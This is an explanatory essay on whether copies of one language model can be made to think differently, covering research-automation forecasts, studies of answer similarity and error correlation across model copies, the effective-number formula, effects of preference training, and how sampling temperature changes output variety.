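# Inducing variation among copies of one AI model through prompting, sampling and fine-tuning

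## Why does it matter whether copies of one AI model can be made to differ?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. With further training, it can also answer questions, write code and carry out research tasks. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights, and whoever holds them can run as many copies of the model at once as their computers allow. The copies start with the same weights, but their outputs can differ because users can give them different instructions, documents and random numbers, and a developer can train some of them further. It is much less clear whether these measures give the copies different ideas and mistakes or only different wording. The answer matters for forecasts of AI progress in which very large numbers of copies do research.

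*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large those numbers could be. It estimates that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the paper treats as one researcher's working day. At that rate, ten trillion tokens a day is equivalent to the work of twenty million researchers, or between two million and two hundred million if the 500,000 figure is off by a factor of ten in either direction. This assumes that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as today's systems do. For comparison, leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. But the calculation only measures how much the copies write, so twenty million copies that all wrote the same research plan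 would still be counted as twenty million researchers.

Phil Trammell (2026), an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this kind of duplication could hold back progress. A factory that doubles its workers, machines and materials can at least make twice as many of the same goods, but when two research teams do the same work, the second result is worth almost nothing. This is because knowledge is nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use it without using it up. Adding researchers therefore speeds up progress only as far as someone can split the research into different useful tasks, run them in parallel and combine the results. Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology", and in his model, whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization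 technology, limits the pace of progress. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual forecasts of explosive progress still hold. If it lags behind the workforce but still improves faster than technology in general, the explosion comes more slowly. If it does worse than that, automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely.

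Trammell writes that AI instances today are much less cognitively diverse than a human team of the same size, which he calls a severe limitation. Even if every instance of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, were as clever as Einstein, their biases would still be highly correlated. A hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein working with Niels Bohr, who disagreed with him about it for decades. Trammell expects investment in fine-tuning (further training on chosen material) and continual learning (training while the model is in use) to eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones, because neural networks are far more malleable than brains. None of this has been measured, and the malleability of networks is a better reason to think developers could make copies differ than to think the differences would help with research.

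Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents (copies that can use tools and work through a task in many steps) the same well-defined research problem and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed period. The problem could be making training more efficient in NanoGPT, a small open-source program for training language models. At some size, extra agents will mostly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way, and the experimenter can then test whether better coordination tools raise that size. The fixed period is meant to separate two causes of slowing progress that are mixed together in historical data: parallel researchers overlap, and the easy ideas run out. The experiment would not show how much of the overlap comes from the copies being alike. Measuring that would also require comparing identical copies with varied ones in groups of the same size.

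### The argument over cloned researchers

The same worry appears in older forum discussions. *How large of an army could you make* examined a plan, then popular among people concerned with AI safety, to build one AI of roughly human level, copy it many times and put the copies to work on making later AI safe. Its rough estimate was that in 2050 the computers used for training could by themselves run a million copies, each at a hundred times human speed. One reader expected the copies to think very much alike and to be no more creative together than a single AI with more bandwidth, because instances of one AI learn from nearly the same data, whereas each human learns from a tiny and unique part of what is available.

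The reply made three points. First, a million copies of one ordinary person could still get a great deal done. Second, the AI would probably have learned from the writing of billions of people, and all their ways of thinking could be latent in it. Third, copies with a memory to read from and write to could diverge by learning from different data and sub-problems, then bring what they had learned back to the group. The first point accepts that the copies are alike but denies that this matters much. The second resembles the later simulator argument, on which a model produces many characters and has no single view of its own. It needs a further step, because latent ways of thinking are useful only if they can be drawn out. The third seems the most promising, but the divergence might not last. In the discussion around *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, one contributor argued that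 developers could merge what separately trained replicas learn and so keep a very large number of them in sync. Every copy would then have the benefit of what any copy had found out, but the copies would be alike again.

The forum post *Rebooting the singularity* later announced a paper, written with Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, that by default assumed the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to effective compute (a parameter, gamma, is set to 1). A critic objected under the post that two AI systems running in parallel are not like two new hires, because each hire brings new ideas, training and background, while each AI is an identical clone. The post's author replied by imagining a machine that duplicates Ava, a talented machine-learning researcher at a top laboratory. New copies of Ava bring no new background, but engineers can retrain and come up with new ideas.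 Ordinary hiring draws on a limited pool of talent, so the more engineers a company takes on, the further they fall below Ava on average. The author concluded that gamma is approximately 1.

The critic granted that a couple of extra copies of Ava would raise output roughly in proportion, but argued that further copies would bring diminishing returns, until the company became a "groupthink factory" with nobody in a position to notice Ava's blind spots. Would asking five instances of ChatGPT for research ideas produce ideas five times as good?

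The two sides partly have different kinds of work in mind. The post described duplicated researchers working on many tasks in parallel, and if those tasks are separate, ten Avas may well do ten times the work of one. The critic was thinking of one open problem and the quality of the best idea anyone has about it. Neither side mentioned that an operator who finds that extra copies add little can sometimes use the same computing power to run fewer copies faster. That helps when the work consists of many steps in sequence, but it doesn't remove a blind spot, because a faster Ava still has it.

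In one project at Anthropic, Nicholas Carlini had a team of agents, all running the company's Claude model, write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. InfoQ (2026) reports that he put no agent in charge of the others and that each would usually take up the "next most obvious" problem. Anthropic's account of the project explains that this worked while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent picked a different one. Later, each agent worked on compiling a different small open-source program. But when they moved on to the Linux kernel, which is a single giant task, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, having sixteen agents did not help until the set-up of the task changed. Carlini then had each agent use the new compiler on only some of the kernel's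 files and GCC, an established compiler, on the rest, so that different agents ran into different failures.

This is good evidence that copies can waste each other's work completely, but weaker evidence that they think alike. Sixteen human programmers might have wasted each other's work in much the same way if they all had to get past the same first bug and nobody assigned the work. The solution was to give the agents different problems to work on, without changing the model.

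The forecasts, for their part, take their figures from human research. In the model that Chan and colleagues use, the quality of AI software, A, improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

where E is the amount of research labour, λ states how strongly progress responds to more labour, and β states how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, and progress keeps accelerating if λ is larger than β. The central estimates, averaged over three subfields of AI, are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With λ at 1.40, doubling the labour makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, which is a long way from two teams writing the same paper twice. The estimates come from work by Ho and Whitfill, who measured labour by counting the distinct authors who had published in a field. Every addition to the workforce in those data was another person, with their own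 education and their own hunches. If the additions are copies, λ could be lower, and in this model a fall from 1.40 to below 1.01 would be enough to stop the acceleration. Chan and colleagues do list duplicated effort among the frictions that could slow progress, and they warn that the estimates are very uncertain and that the rapid growth of computing power over the same years may have inflated them.

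### What can make one copy differ from another

Duplicates of an engineer like Ava would start to change the next morning, whether anyone planned it or not, but a model's weights normally stay fixed after training, however long a copy works. Any difference between two copies of a model therefore has to come from somewhere else.

A copy of a model writes its answer one token at a time, starting from its context, which includes instructions, documents, memory, tool results and earlier turns of the conversation. The program uses the weights and the context to calculate a probability for every possible next token, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the process. Two copies with the same weights, context and random picks therefore write the same text, apart from occasional differences caused by rounding in the hardware. Trammell counts it as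 an advantage that new instances can start with identical weights and contexts, because nobody has to spend years educating them. But this also means that no instance starts with anything to contribute that the others lack.

There are five common ways to make copies of a model differ. The easiest is sampling, which changes only the random picks. The sampling seed is a number that fixes those picks. The temperature is a setting that spreads the choice of each token more evenly across the candidates when it is high and concentrates it on the likeliest ones when it is low. A persona prompt has a copy answer as a described person or type of expert, such as a sceptical statistician. Copies can also get different contexts, such as different documents, tools or parts of the task. A persona prompt changes the context too, but it deserves separate treatment because it usually adds no new information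 about the problem.

Sampling, persona prompts and different contexts leave the weights unchanged, whereas fine-tuning changes them. A developer trains a copy further on one field, role or type of data to produce a specialist fine-tune. The remaining method is to repeat the training, or only the fine-tuning, with a different training seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the examples. Even with the same data, the weights will differ. Repeating the whole training of a large model is by far the most expensive of the five methods, and it produces a sibling of the first model rather than a copy.

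Small differences between copies can also grow when nobody intends them to. In another Anthropic experiment, 45 agents received an identical prompt asking them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each had its own virtual machine and access to a shared forum. Once two agents in such a group open different files, their contexts differ, and everything they write afterwards may differ too. Reading one another's posts could make them more similar again.

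### Wording, ideas, approach and mistakes

Two copies can differ in at least four ways. They can differ in wording, which here includes tone and format, or in ideas, meaning what they propose. They can also differ in approach, meaning how they frame the problem and what method they use to look for an answer. Finally, they can differ in their mistakes, so that one is wrong where the other is right. Surface variation means that the copies differ only in wording.

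Suppose an engineer asks ten copies of a model how to speed up a training run. Each step takes one second, of which the chips spend 0.6 seconds idle, waiting for data, and 0.4 seconds doing arithmetic. The engineer does not know this and gives all ten copies the same short description of the run, with a different sampling seed for each.

Of the ten answers, one is a checklist, one is a chatty paragraph, one opens with a warning about costs, and another is mostly code. Hardly a sentence appears twice. But every answer recommends storing the numbers at lower precision, which would halve the time for the arithmetic and shorten the step from 1.0 seconds to 0.8. All ten copies rely on what usually helps, and none suggests measuring where the time goes or notices the idle chips. A word-by-word comparison would show plenty of variety, but the engineer learns nothing useful from the last nine answers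 that wasn't in the first.

Now suppose the ideas differ. One copy recommends lower precision, another a faster routine for the slowest calculation, and a third a tool that merges many small operations into a few large ones. Different ideas are more useful because the engineer can try them all. But every proposal speeds up the arithmetic, and the step would still take 0.6 seconds even if the arithmetic took no time.

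To get below that, at least one copy has to approach the problem differently. One might ask for a timing profile before recommending anything, which would reveal the idle chips. Another might ask whether the run needs so many steps, and test on small models whether a different training schedule reaches the same quality sooner.

Even these two copies could share a mistake. Both might assume that whatever works in a brief trial will also work in the full run. If that assumption is false, both will fail, even though their methods are quite different. Two copies can also follow the same method but make errors at different points, in which case comparing their answers exposes the errors. An engineer who wants one copy to check another's work therefore needs copies that make different mistakes, whether or not their methods differ. A copy that shares the false assumption behind a plan will approve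 it, and unvaried copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

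## How alike are copies of one model, and how is it measured?

Researchers measure how alike copies are in two main ways. Some compare the texts the copies write, and others ask questions with known answers and count how often the copies get the same ones wrong. The two methods can disagree, because similar texts may not share an idea, and texts that look nothing alike can contain the same error. The baseline is a set of copies that have the same weights and prompt and differ only in their random sampling. Any attempt to make copies vary has to produce more variation than this.

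### How similar are the answers?

Counting shared words is a poor test of likeness, as the engineer's ten answers showed, so researchers often use embeddings instead. An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a long list of numbers, and its training gives texts with related meanings similar lists. One can picture each list as an arrow pointing in some direction. The cosine similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

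similarity = (x · y) / (|x| · |y|)

Here x and y are the two lists, x · y is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and |x| and |y| are the lengths of the arrows. Two texts score 1 if their arrows point the same way and 0 if the arrows are at right angles.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used this score to test how far language models repeat themselves when a request has no single right answer. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that real users had typed into a chatbot, and tested the models on 100 that people had confirmed were open-ended. These included requests for a metaphor involving time, a tip on managing a team, and a motto for a social media page about success. Each of the 25 models in the main results answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1.0, choosing only among the likeliest tokens that together held 90% of the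 probability. The researchers then compared every pair of answers that a model had given to the same request and averaged the scores.

For 79% of the combinations of model and request, that average was above 0.8. Random pairs of answers from the whole collection, usually to different requests, scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Larger models tended to give more similar answers. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the version with 72 billion parameters (individual weights) averaged above 0.8 on 74 of the 100 requests, while the version with half a billion did so on only 24. The small model's answers weren't necessarily more creative, since off-topic answers also score as different.

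Rewording a request made the answers only slightly less similar. Jiang and colleagues had a language model write four paraphrases of each of 30 requests and collected answers from 42 models. The average similarity was 0.82 between answers to the same wording and 0.78 between answers to different wordings of the same request.

Different models also resembled one another, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, from companies on different continents, scored 0.81, and two Qwen models produced an identical nine-word motto. Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 metaphors about time in two dimensions and saw two groups, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver.

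Comparing a score of 0.8 with 0.1 or 0.2 is misleading, because two answers to the same request share a topic, a language, a rough length and a chatbot's manner, whether or not they share an idea. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured how similar two answers to the same request are when their ideas differ, for example when one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. The study used answers that Jiang's team had shared from 43 of the original models, and sorted them into ideas in two ways. For 50 requests, a clustering program grouped answers whose embeddings lay close together. For 15 other requests, a language model, Claude Fable 5, read 100 answers per request and labeled each with one core idea, without using embeddings.

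Pairs of answers that the clustering assigned to different ideas had a median similarity of 0.72, and 32% of them scored above 0.8. For pairs that the labels assigned to different ideas, the median was 0.70 and 20% scored above 0.8. So a score above 0.8 doesn't show that two answers share an idea, and much of what looked like repetition comes from answering the same request.

Some repetition remains, though. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8 even with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is 1.9 times the share among pairs with different ideas when the clustering is used to tell ideas apart, and 3.1 times when the labels are used. The true excess could be larger, because the pairs with different ideas also come from language models, which may share habits of style that make their answers to one request more alike. Schaeffer and colleagues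 also ran 15 mostly newer models, among them Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on requests for metaphors about twelve topics. The average similarity within a model was 0.805, so the newer models were not noticeably less repetitive by this measure.

They then examined the metaphors directly, without using embeddings. The researchers labelled 15 answers as examples, and Claude Fable 5 recorded what each of 750 new answers compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4% and a weaver in 13.6% (some answers offered several metaphors). In the answers that Jiang's team had shared, the river appeared in 90.2%, and no other metaphor appeared in more than 4.5%. One idea dominates, followed by a long tail of rare ones, with no second large group.

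Schaeffer and colleagues find the tail of rare metaphors encouraging because these alternatives already appear without special effort, and a better prompt might make them more common. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks for copies of a single model. Most of the tail came from 132 answers that offered several metaphors to choose from, and only five of the 15 models produced such answers. Of the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether each model has its own tail, so some of the rare metaphors may depend on pooling several models.

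Time is also an extreme case. When Claude Fable 5 sorted answers on all twelve topics by their core idea, the most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time but only 23% of those about nature. The answers about time therefore can't support a general claim about how repetitive copies are.

These two studies also can't show whether models repeat themselves more than people do, because neither includes human answers to the same requests. People have used the river as a metaphor for time since at least Heraclitus, and a crowd of them might favour it just as strongly. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but dropped them as a comparison because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. The lack of a human comparison is a serious problem for Jiang and colleagues' warning that models will narrow human thought. It matters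 less to someone who runs a thousand copies and wants to know how many different ideas they will produce, because if four answers in five are the same idea, most of the copies are redundant whatever people would have done.

The same caution applies to similarity between models. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average, and interpreted this as strong convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the number would be one if each model's answers formed a separate cluster, and about 22 if the models were indistinguishable. Eight is closer to one than to 22, and nobody knows what the number would be for 25 varied writers.

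### Asking for something different

If repetition comes partly from how models answer a plain request, a different request might prevent it. Jiang and colleagues tried the sampling method min-p, found that most of the repetition remained, and argued that developers should also address the problem in training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampling method is little evidence about other remedies, especially since human ratings collected by min-p's inventors show no clear gain in variety from it.

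The researchers tried five new ways of asking for a metaphor, all chosen before they saw any results. One asked for an original metaphor that avoids clichés. Another told the model to work out what most language models would write and then do something else. The most effective told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Across twelve topics and 15 models, each new wording spread the embeddings more widely than the plain request did, by most measures. One of these measures, effective rank, estimates how many independent directions the answers vary in. The poet prompt raised it from 17.4 to 28.9 on average within a model, and from 43.7 to 120.2 when the researchers pooled all the models.

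But when Claude Fable 5 sorted the answers by idea, most of the gain disappeared. The pooled answers to the plain request were as varied as 3.34 equally common ideas would be, compared with 3.99 for the poet prompt, a difference small enough to be chance. The most common idea's share of the answers that the labeller could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. But the answers that fitted no idea shared by enough others rose from 20% of the total to around 40%, which makes both measures hard to interpret. Some of those answers may be original and others just obscure. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't check whether the new metaphors were good.

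A prompt can readily spread answers out in embedding space, but it is unclear how much of that spread comes from new ideas and how much from new vocabulary. This uncertainty affects every study that measures variety with embeddings alone. Among the answers that Claude Fable 5 labelled, a pair that shared an idea was only about 73% likely to have a higher embedding similarity than a pair that didn't, where chance would give 50%.

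The score can also understate the difference between answers that use different methods. In the example of the slow training run, a page that recommends lower precision and one that requires a timing profile first could have very close embeddings because they cover the same subject in the same terms, but only the second would lead to the discovery of the idle chips. A haiku and a memo recommending the same change might score as further apart.

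### How often are copies wrong together?

Researchers usually measure shared mistakes with the error correlation, r. For questions with right or wrong answers, they mark each answer 1 if wrong and 0 if right, then calculate how closely one copy's marks follow another's from question to question.

Take 100 questions, of which each copy gets about 30 wrong. If all the copies get the same 30 wrong, r is 1. If each copy has a 30% chance of going wrong on every question, r is 0, because knowing where one copy failed is no help in guessing where the next will. Copies that differ only in their random picks can fall anywhere between these extremes, and for them r has a simple form:

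r = (variance of p) / (m · (1 − m))

where p is the model's chance of getting a particular question wrong and m is the average of p over all the questions. The variance measures how widely p is spread from one question to the next. If a model never fails on half the questions and fails on each of the others 60% of the time, m is 0.3 and r is about 0.43. In other words, r between copies of one model shows how consistently the model fails in the same places.

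There is a standard way to turn r into a number of copies. Suppose that the copies estimate quantities and somebody averages their estimates. Each copy's error has a part that all the copies share, with variance S, and a part of its own, with variance U. The error of a single copy has variance S + U. In an average of N copies, the individual parts partly cancel, but the shared part does not shrink at all, so the variance is

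S + U/N

The error correlation is the shared fraction of the total, r = S / (S + U). If we choose units in which S + U = 1, then S is r and U is 1 − r, and the variance of the average becomes

r + (1 − r)/N = (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

An average of n completely independent copies would have a variance of 1/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number, the number of independent copies that would do as well as the N correlated ones:

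n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

When r is 0, n equals N, and when r is 1, n equals 1 however many copies there are. As N grows, n approaches a ceiling of 1/r. At a correlation of 0.5, for example, n never exceeds 2. The formula comes from survey sampling, where ten members of one household give a pollster less information than ten strangers do.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to four small open models, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM families. Each model chose between one true and one false answer to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions. When two copies of the same model answered separately, their errors correlated at 0.679 on average, ranging from 0.588 for Llama to 0.833 for Mistral. For ten copies, the formula's denominator is 1 + 9 × 0.679, or 7.11, so the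 ten are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Errors from copies of different models correlated at 0.396, which makes ten such copies equivalent to about 2.2.

The team also let copies of Llama trade in a simulated prediction market, where traders buy shares in an answer and the price serves as the group's estimate of how likely it is. Each copy started with $100, saw the current price before trading and bet when its confidence in an answer was higher than the price implied. Ten copies together picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy alone. The difference is within the margin of error, but there is no sign that the nine extra copies helped. Markets of five, ten, twenty and forty copies all scored between 66% and 70%.

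A group worth 1.4 forecasters can do no better than one because the effective number describes how much averaging steadies an estimate, and a steadier estimate can still be wrong. In the example above, where the model fails 60% of the time on half the questions, a large group voting by majority would get nearly all of that half wrong. Its accuracy would be about 50%, compared with 70% for a single copy, even though r is only 0.43.

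### Estimates, votes and forecasts

The strongest result for identical copies comes from Fortuna and Bertalanič's *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026). They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for a quantity that one can only estimate, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer a hundred times too large is off by 2. The errors in two answers from the same model to the same question correlated at 0.906. Thirty answers from one model therefore give only as much information as 1.10 independent answers.

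Averaging the estimates of thirty copies reduced the error by a median of 1.7% across the models, and by 5.4% at most. It would have reduced the error by 74% to 79% if the copies' errors had been equally likely to fall on either side of the truth.

Fortuna and Bertalanič also checked whether the copies were influencing or tracking one another, and found that they weren't. After subtracting the model's average error on each question, they found that the copies' remaining errors were almost uncorrelated. Suppose the true answer is 100 million and the model's estimates scatter around one million. One copy might say 700,000 and another 1.5 million, and these departures from the model's average are independent. Averaging the estimates removes the departures but leaves an answer of about one million, which is still a hundred times too small.

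All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, as if drawn towards about a million, but this accounted for only 17% of the shared error in the median model. Errors were also correlated between different models, at 0.591, so thirty draws from different models would be equivalent to 1.65 independent draws. Fortuna and Bertalanič cannot tell how much of this correlation comes from training on similar text and how much from the questions themselves. Mistakes in the answer key contribute a little.

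The correlation also depends on which questions the researchers choose. On 15 questions about how many objects are in a container, with true answers between 13 and 382, it was 0.733 for copies of one model and 0.368 for different models, though these figures are rough because there were so few questions. A benchmark that mixes very easy questions with very hard ones will raise the correlation for any group, including a human one, because everyone gets the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong. The gap between copies of one model and different models on the same questions is therefore more informative than either figure alone.

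A project manager would often want a vote rather than an average, for instance on whether to accept a piece of code. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 such votes from 28 models. The models approved or rejected factual claims, solutions to maths problems, short programs and answers to questions about common misconceptions. A majority vote of three samples from one model barely improved on a single sample.

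Li and Hai describe this with a latent correlation. They assume that each yes or no vote depends on a hidden score, that the vote is yes when the score passes a cutoff, and that two voters' scores may be correlated. They then estimate the correlation between the scores from the votes. This estimate is generally higher than the plain correlation between the votes, so it can't be compared directly with the values of r above. Between samples of one model it had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, and between open models from different families it was about 0.6.

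In the simplest version of their model, all voters are equally accurate and equally correlated, and even an infinitely large majority vote keeps an error rate of

Φ( −Φ⁻¹(a) / √ρ )

where a is the accuracy of one voter, ρ is the latent correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a score into a probability. For voters who are right 80% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.6 means that unlimited voting lowers the error rate from 20% to about 14%. At 0.84 it falls only to about 18%.

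Mixing models from different companies doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, so the three together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but took that range from earlier work and did not measure it on these questions. Part of the correlation is also unavoidable, because when an event that looked unlikely happens, every forecaster who gave it a low probability is wrong in the same direction, even if they reasoned independently.

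The formula gives the following values for these studies. Li and Hai's figures are missing because theirs is a different kind of correlation.

| Study and group | Error correlation r | Ten are worth | A thousand are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues, copies of one model | 0.679 | 1.41 | 1.47 |
| Begin and colleagues, different models | 0.396 | 2.19 | 2.52 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič, copies of one model | 0.906 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
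| Fortuna and Bertalanič, different models | 0.591 | 1.58 | 1.69 |
| Spiro, models from different companies | 0.77 | 1.26 | 1.30 |

Going from ten copies to a thousand adds almost nothing in any row of the table, but switching from copies of one model to different models adds something in both studies that tried it. The models in those two studies had at most 72 billion parameters. It is uncertain whether today's largest models are any better, but Begin and colleagues cite a survey of more than 350 models in which more capable models had more correlated errors.

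These numbers also measure only part of the value of a thousand researchers. They apply to groups that all answer the same question and pool the results, not to copies that work on separate tasks. They also require an answer key. An experimenter can mark a TruthfulQA answer at once, but nobody can mark a proposal for a new training method until somebody has tried it. Marking answers right or wrong hides how the copies reached them. Two copies that reach the same wrong number by different routes count as perfectly alike, although an engineer who compared their working might find the error.

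### Does preference training make the mistakes more alike?

Developers usually turn a language model into an assistant by training it further in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers in which people or another model have picked the better one. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), changes the weights so that the preferred answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely.

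Begin and colleagues argue that preference training causes much of the correlation. Their best evidence comes from Tulu 3, a family of models from the research institute AllenAI, which has published the weights from before and after this stage. The error correlation between copies rose after DPO from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter model. A later stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can verify, added only 0.03, within the margin of error. A base model from the Llama family, trained only to predict text, had a correlation of 0.36.

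A second pair of models, from Princeton, showed a larger increase, from 0.18 to 0.64. But before DPO, the Princeton model answered only 54.3% of two-option questions correctly, which is close to guessing. Copies that guess make independent mistakes, and that kind of variety isn't useful to a research team. The Tulu figures are better evidence because those models scored well above chance both before and after DPO.

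The formula for r between copies of one model suggests a plausible mechanism. Preference training makes the model more decided, moving its chance of error on each question towards 0 or 1, so the copies agree more often, whether they are right or wrong. This needn't make the group worse overall. The effective number measures how many copies' worth of independent judgement a group has, not how accurate each copy is. After preference training, the effective number for ten copies of the 70-billion-parameter Tulu fell from 1.9 to 1.3, but each copy's accuracy rose from 67.9% to 78.1%.

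The before-and-after comparisons make it likely that preference training raised the correlation in these models on these questions. They give less support to Begin and colleagues' broad conclusion that better-aligned models will make less independent crowds. All the tests use TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are misconceptions common in the training text, so copies may share more errors there than elsewhere, as Begin and colleagues acknowledge. The correlation of 0.36 in the Llama base model also suggests that a good part of the similarity exists before preference training.

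### Many reports from one source

Copies can also agree because they have all read the same thing, which has nothing to do with their weights. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, distinguishes the number of agents and reports from the number of independent sources behind them. The title refers to Sybil attacks, in which one participant in a network pretends to be many. Bara calls a new report redundant if it gives no further information about the question to somebody who already has the earlier reports. A report can be redundant even if it comes from a different agent, uses different words and makes a different argument.

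Bara used more than 20,000 calls to a language model to have agents extract information from invented documents whose true values were known. A program then combined the agents' reports as if they were independent and gave a range in which the true value should lie. With one report from one source, the range contained the true value 94% of the time. With 32 reports from the same source, it did so only 26% of the time, because the program counted repeated information as independent evidence and made the range far too narrow. When Bara kept the number of reports the same and increased the number of sources to 16, the overconfidence disappeared.

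Reading a document several times can help somewhat, since one reading may catch what another missed. But the agents tended to misread a document in the same way, with a correlation of 0.719 between their errors in extracting the same information. By the effective-number formula, even an unlimited number of such readings would correct these errors no better than about 1.4 independent readings.

A coordinator cannot reliably spot redundant reports by looking for similar texts. Bara tested a program that grouped reports in this way, and varied the form of the reports separately from the number of sources behind them. Changing the form shifted the average number of groups the program found by 1.4, while quadrupling the number of sources shifted it by only 0.04, which could be chance. A better program would not fully solve the problem, because the same texts can come from very different histories.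 If two copies run separate tests and both report that a change made training 12% faster, the second report confirms the first, even if the wording is identical. If both took the figure from one blog post, the second report adds no evidence, however differently it is phrased. To tell these cases apart, a coordinator has to record which tests each copy ran and which documents it read.

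## What does random sampling change?

Each time a language model has to choose a token, it first gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. At temperature T, a token i with score zᵢ has the probability

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose a copy has to write the first word of its advice on the slow training run, and only three words have any real chance. "Lower" would lead to advice on lower precision, "Merge" to advice on merging small operations, and "Profile" to a timing profile. Their scores are 2, 1 and 0.

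| First word | Score | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Merge | 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Profile | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 doubles the chance of "Profile", so about 19 copies in a hundred, rather than nine, would start by looking for where the time goes. At a very high temperature the three words are almost equally likely. At temperature 0, which programs treat as an instruction to take the top-scoring token every time, every copy writes "Lower". No temperature makes "Profile" the most likely word, because dividing all the scores by the same number keeps them in the same order. Changing the order requires different scores, which means a different context or different weights.

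The sampling seed determines which of the three words a copy writes by fixing a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.67 gives "Lower", a number between 0.67 and 0.91 gives "Merge", and anything higher gives "Profile". Running a thousand copies with different seeds therefore gives a thousand draws from the same probabilities. No seed makes a copy more inventive in general, and a seed that produced a good answer to one question is no more likely than any other to produce a good answer to the next.

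Very little randomness is enough to make two texts differ. If the most likely token has a 90% chance at every step and a single alternative has the other 10%, two copies choose the same token 82% of the time. The chance that they still match word for word after twenty tokens is about 2%. Most of these differences don't change the content, since a copy that writes "reduce" where another writes "lower" will usually go on to give the same advice.

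A few splits have large effects. Once a copy has written "Profile", it will most likely go on to describe profiling tools, and it becomes much less likely to give advice about precision. One draw at the start can decide the method of a ten-page answer. The first item in a list of ideas can influence later items in a similar way. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) gives the example of a list of fitness products that opens with a smart device for tracking progress. Many of the later products may also combine sensors with feedback.

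### Does a higher temperature produce more ideas?

Deng and colleagues tested GPT-4o at different temperatures. At each temperature, they ran 99 separate sessions, asked for ten fitness products per session, and compared the results with 990 ideas from 99 people. A language model classified every idea by its fitness goal, the psychological need it served and the form of the product. This scheme used 28 categories across the three attributes, giving 810 possible combinations, and did not require embeddings.

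Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the number of categories from 22 to 23 and the number of combinations from 89 to 97. The people covered all 28 categories and 209 combinations. The higher temperature closed about 7% of the gap with people in combinations, far less than a one-sentence persona did in the same study. At 2.0, the text was garbled too often to classify reliably.

High temperatures can garble text because the vocabulary is so large. At most positions in a sentence, only a handful of the tens of thousands of tokens make sense. Each unsuitable token has a tiny probability, but a high temperature raises all of these probabilities at once. If their combined probability reaches 1% per step, a 500-token answer has a more than 99% chance of containing at least one unsuitable token, which then becomes part of the context for the rest of the answer. Programs often reduce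 this problem by sampling only from the most likely tokens, but this also removes some of the variety that the higher temperature was meant to add.

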